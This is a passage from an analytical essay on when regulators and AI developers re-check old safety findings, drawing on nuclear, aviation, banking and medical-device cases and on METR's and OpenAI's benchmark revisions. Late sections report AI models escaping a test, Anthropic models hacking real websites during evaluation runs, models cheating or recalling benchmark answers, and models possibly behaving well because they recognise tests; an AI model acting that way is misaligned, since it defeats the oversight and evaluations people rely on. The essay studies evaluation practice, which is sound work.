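In 2022 the NRC put the value of avoiding one person-rem at $5,200. The benefit is therefore about $4.2 million, slightly more than the cost. If the plant will close in five years, the benefit is only about $1 million and the requirement fails the test. (The accident figures are invented, and a real analysis would also count damage to property and discount future benefits.)

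The test has three exceptions, in which the NRC does not have to justify the cost. It can make a plant comply with its existing licence, the existing rules or its own written commitments. It can also order whatever is necessary for adequate protection of the public, and it can redefine what adequate protection means. A federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it seemed to let the NRC weigh costs even where adequate protection was at stake.

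It therefore matters whether fixing a problem means meeting a higher standard or finally meeting the old one. The NRC has to show that a newly invented fire barrier is worth the money before requiring it, but not if the existing barrier never worked, because then the plant was out of compliance all along.

### Fire wraps that failed later tests

Some plants protect their shutdown system cables with a fire-resistant wrap. The wrap must withstand a fire for one hour where there are detectors and sprinklers, and for three hours where there are not.

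In the 1980s the NRC accepted a fire-barrier wrap called Thermo-Lag, relying largely on test reports from its manufacturer, and dozens of reactors installed it. In 1992 samples failed in tests for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The NRC told plants to treat the material as a broken barrier and compensate, usually with fire watches. Six years later it was still issuing orders setting deadlines for plants to finish their repairs.

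A second wrap, Hemyc, failed the NRC's own full-scale tests in 2005. Its outer covering could shrink in a fire and open the joints, exposing the cables inside. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*, the agency notified the 11 plants that used Hemyc so they could take compensatory measures. In April 2006 it sent a follow-up letter to ensure that plants evaluated all their fire barriers and made permanent corrections. It made sense to re-check more than Hemyc, since a plant that had trusted one bad test report might have trusted others.

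The re-check still took a long time. In 1993 the NRC's chairman promised Congress that the agency would assess the effectiveness of fire wraps. In June 2008 GAO still listed the question as unresolved, citing a January report by the NRC's inspector general. That report found that nobody had run the endurance tests needed to qualify one key wrap as a one-hour or three-hour barrier. A month after GAO's audit, the NRC described the fire barrier issues as addressed in a backgrounder, because it had reviewed every plant's reply and closed out its letter. A plant's reply is weaker evidence than a fire test, so GAO's worry could be right even though the NRC had finished its review.

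GAO also connects the wraps with the fire watches that went on for years, many of which began because a wrap had failed.

### The Boeing 787 battery

The FAA's rules for aircraft batteries predated large lithium-ion batteries, so in October 2007 the agency issued special conditions for those on the Boeing 787. In March 2008 the standards group RTCA published DO-311, a fuller set of tests for rechargeable lithium batteries. The FAA approved the 787 in August 2011 under the 2007 conditions and did not require Boeing to meet the newer standard.

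Aviation authorities normally fix the rules for a new aircraft early because a manufacturer cannot keep redesigning it as standards change. But DO-311 had been available for more than three years when the FAA gave its approval.

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in an empty Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery failed on another 787 over Japan, and the FAA grounded the 787. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, published its report on the Boston fire in 2014. The board found that a short circuit inside one cell had overheated it, and that the heat had spread to neighbouring cells. It blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission.

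Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two failures in fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures would have been at most 0.01, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 20,000.

The aircraft were back in service within a few months, with more insulation between the cells and a steel battery box that vents outside the aircraft. Boeing used DO-311 to test the new design. Nobody can be sure the same tests would have exposed the fault in 2011, but the FAA could have asked Boeing to run them once for information, without reopening the whole approval. That would have cost very little compared with grounding the fleet.

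### The European Central Bank's review of bank models

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the eurozone's largest banks in November 2014. It inherited hundreds of risk models that national supervisors had approved under different standards. Between 2016 and 2021 it re-checked the most important ones while writing its own guide to how it expected banks to apply the rules.

The ECB carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 deficiencies. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets rose by about €275 billion, an increase of about 12% for the models the ECB examined. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's lending and other assets, weighted by risk, and the bank must hold capital equal to a percentage of them. At a requirement of 10%, for example, the banks would have needed another €27.5 billion in capital.

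Very few of these problems would have set off a trigger. The ECB found them without needing a bank to fail first. The overall error was also in the direction that saves banks money.

Despite the deficiencies, the ECB let the banks keep using their models, in some cases with limits or an added margin of conservatism until the banks fixed the problems. Re-checking an approval doesn't have to mean withdrawing it, and a company that knows this has less reason to resist. But the review took about five years and did not cover every model.

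### Medical devices certified under old rules

The European Union tried to re-check every medical device but did not have enough inspectors. Its 2017 regulation replaced older directives and required manufacturers to get new certificates from notified bodies, the private organisations that assess devices. Old certificates were to lapse by May 2024. By October 2022 the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 new certificates, while nearly 23,000 old ones were due to expire, so hospitals could have lost devices that had nothing wrong with them.

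In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines. Most devices in the highest risk class, and many implants in the class below, can stay on sale under their old certificates until 31 December 2027. Most lower-risk devices that need a certificate have until 31 December 2028. The manufacturer has to meet several conditions:

- The device still complies with the old directive and poses no unacceptable risk.
- The manufacturer does not significantly change its design or intended purpose.
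- The manufacturer had a quality system under the new regulation, and had applied for a new certificate, by 26 May 2024.
- It had signed an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024.

The newer rules on monitoring devices and reporting incidents also apply to the old devices, so a manufacturer has to collect the information that might show a need to act sooner.

The second condition would be hard to apply to an AI model because, unlike a hip implant, a model can change after it is tested. A month later, its developer may give it new tools or more computing power for each answer. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 simply have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

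### METR's new estimates for old models

One of the clearest re-checks in AI came from METR, an outside evaluator. On 29 January 2026, it published a revised version of its measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time (METR, 2026). It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. METR then used the new suite, which had grown from 170 tasks to 228, to measure older models again.

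| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models had not changed, so these differences come from the mix of tasks, the software that runs them, and chance. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The revision also made progress since 2023 look faster, with the measured task length doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

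If a developer had set a safety threshold at three hours (180 minutes), GPT-5 would have passed on the old estimate and failed on the new one. But the old confidence interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes, so a developer that used a proper safety margin would never have ruled out the danger. A wide margin at the start saves some re-checking later, but not all of it, because the new estimate for the November version of GPT-4 fell just outside its old interval.

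METR also repeated the old tasks with five models to test how much of the change came from switching to different testing software. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell from 289 minutes to 270, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Two models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them. METR concluded that the software explained a fairly small share of the overall change. Because METR changed one thing at a time and published the old and new results together, readers could see which results had changed and by how much.

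METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, the oldest would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and others had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on two models, including o1-preview, just before they were withdrawn, and had to use the old software for them. An outsider who waits for better guidance may therefore find that the model is no longer available to test.

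The January figures also needed correcting. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page logs a 3 March fix to a statistical mistake and a warning, added on 8 May, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In another analysis that March, METR (2026) considered different modelling assumptions, such as letting a task's difficulty for models differ from the time people need. It thought these relatively unlikely to move results outside the existing confidence intervals.

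### OpenAI's withdrawal of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real open-source projects. OpenAI created it in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and threw out the bad ones. It was partly a safety test because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's frontier safety framework.

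In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct answers. One problem required the model to create a function with a particular name that was not in the instructions.

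That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also found that the leading models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and for one of them it recalled release notes that pointed to the answer.

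These two faults affect an old safety finding in opposite ways. A model that has seen the answers scores too high, so if it still scored below the threshold, the finding is, if anything, stronger than it looked. Faulty problems make a model score too low, which could hide a danger. Suppose a developer set its threshold at 45% and an old model solved 200 of the 500 problems, or 40%. If the model failed all 82 faulty problems, it solved 200 of the other 418, or 48%, and should have counted as over the threshold.

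OpenAI did not revisit any earlier safety rating when it withdrew the benchmark. It had already dropped the Medium level when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, so no Medium rating was left to correct. But the company said its framework still tracks progress on autonomous software engineering, so the benchmark scores may have influenced later judgements too.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, automated reviewers working with a researcher judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

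The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are probably undeserved, since some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

If a developer had re-checked all its old models on SWE-Bench Pro as soon as OpenAI recommended the benchmark, it would have had to do the work again. This is a good argument for waiting until new guidance has been used in practice, at least if the old finding is not obviously wrong.

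Developers can sometimes re-check a finding without rerunning the evaluation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. If a developer has kept a model's result on each task, it can leave out the 82 faulty tasks and recalculate the score in minutes, even for a model it no longer runs. This doesn't help if the new guidance calls for tasks the model never attempted.

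### Duties to update AI assessments

The EU Code of Practice has the most relevant trigger for re-checking of the rules that apply to AI developers. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The Code's examples include serious incidents, new tools and changes in how people use the model. They also include developments that undermine the validity of the tests or materially improve the state of the art in testing.

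So a developer that relied on SWE-bench Verified to accept a risk would probably have had to update its report after the audit. It is less clear whether a new NIST document would count as a material improvement in methods. Under the Code, the developer makes the first judgement about whether an update is due and has a "reasonable" time to complete it. A signatory must in any case send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

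Anthropic reviews its models mainly on a schedule. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each must cover every model it offers to the public at that point. A model offered for two years would therefore be reviewed at least four times, though Anthropic may analyse similar models together. The requirement no longer applies to a model once Anthropic retires it.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Finding a better test does not by itself trigger either requirement.

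If Anthropic starts using an in-scope model internally between two reports, the policy also requires the next report to discuss whether that decision still "appears reasonable" in light of new information. This rule is useful but covers a narrow set of decisions. Anthropic could ask the same question about any finding that a model was below a threshold.

Anthropic's thresholds have also changed. The July version of its policy clarifies that the company would not count the automated research threshold as crossed if AI had greatly sped up research but overall progress was constant or slowing. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" the people concerned, but now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give such people significant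 uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

On a plain reading, the same models might have crossed the old threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat, which may be a good reason for the change. A weapons programme that already employs experts could find a model helpful without becoming much more dangerous. But when a threshold changes just as models approach it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the new one is better or only more convenient. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event.

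As a safeguard suggested by METR's practice, a developer could assess its models against both the old and new thresholds for one or two reports after a change, and publish both results. If a model passes only under the new threshold, the developer would have to explain why the old one was wrong.

### Whether any developer has reopened a finding

Changes in testing guidance do not appear to have led any AI developer to publicly reopen a finding that a model was below a capability threshold. Little final guidance exists yet that could have prompted a developer to do so. But OpenAI's two audits provided the same kind of new information, and they did not lead to a reopened finding either.

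Developers have reopened other assessments, and the closest case is Anthropic's February rating of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after discovering the eleven-month gap in its filters. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

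Anthropic's re-check of those conversations shows that a large review can be practical. A model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still corrected the February rating, partly because it now thought other faults of this kind were more likely.

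Anthropic ran another large review, covering 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a test. The review found three incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked real websites. As thezvi points out, Anthropic had not noticed these incidents until what happened at OpenAI prompted the search.

A spot check would very likely have missed the incidents. If each was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including one. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, period and types of test the review covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents.

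METR's outside review of the February finding on automated research was also a re-check, but METR was judging the quality of Anthropic's argument, not applying new guidance.

### Which findings to re-check first

A developer cannot re-check everything whenever a standards body publishes a document. METR says measuring one model typically takes at least one to two weeks. At that rate, the 19 models it left out in January would have taken about four to nine months to test one after another.

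The backfit rule suggests how to limit the work. If the new guidance reveals that an old test never measured what the developer thought it did, the old finding has no support, and the developer should re-check it or withdraw it whatever the cost. If the old test was sound and the new one is merely better, the developer can compare cost and benefit. A re-check is then worth doing if:

chance that it overturns the finding × harm that someone could still prevent > cost of the re-check

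Suppose a re-check costs $200,000 and has a 2% chance of overturning the finding. The other figures are equally hypothetical.

| Model | What a bad result could still change | Preventable harm | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Still on sale | The developer adds safeguards or withdraws the model | $50 million | $1 million |
| Retired, with nothing built on the finding | Almost nothing | Close to zero | Close to zero |
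| Weights released to the public | Others prepare defences | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Retired, but four current models rely on the finding | The developer reassesses all four | $200 million | $4 million |

Re-checking findings about a retired model is usually not worth the money, though the developer may still be able to do it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. METR depends on public access, so it cannot re-check a model once that access ends.

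Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them, although anyone can still test the model again in ten years' time. On these figures the re-check costs more than it is worth, but that could change if the finding warned other developers not to release something similar, because it could then prevent much more harm. Since a mistake is so hard to correct after release, the developer should spend more on testing beforehand.

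The last row in the table is the most important and the easiest to overlook. Developers often argue that a new model is safe partly because it resembles an older one that was safe. For example, Anthropic's argument about hidden misalignment in its August Risk Report relies partly on its experience with earlier models. If those models behaved well because they recognised the tests, the mistaken findings about them also affect the newer assessment, and re-testing only the newest model may not reveal the mistake. Developers should record which findings each assessment relies on, so that they know which assessments to reopen when a finding turns out to be wrong.

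Re-checking Opus 4.6 now has little direct benefit, because Anthropic has released much more capable models since February. But it could help show how far to trust staff surveys. When someone builds a working test of whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic could run it on Opus 4.6 and compare the result with the answers from the 16 employees it surveyed. One old model would not settle the question, but Anthropic has continued to rely on its staff's judgement, and nobody has yet checked that judgement against such a test.
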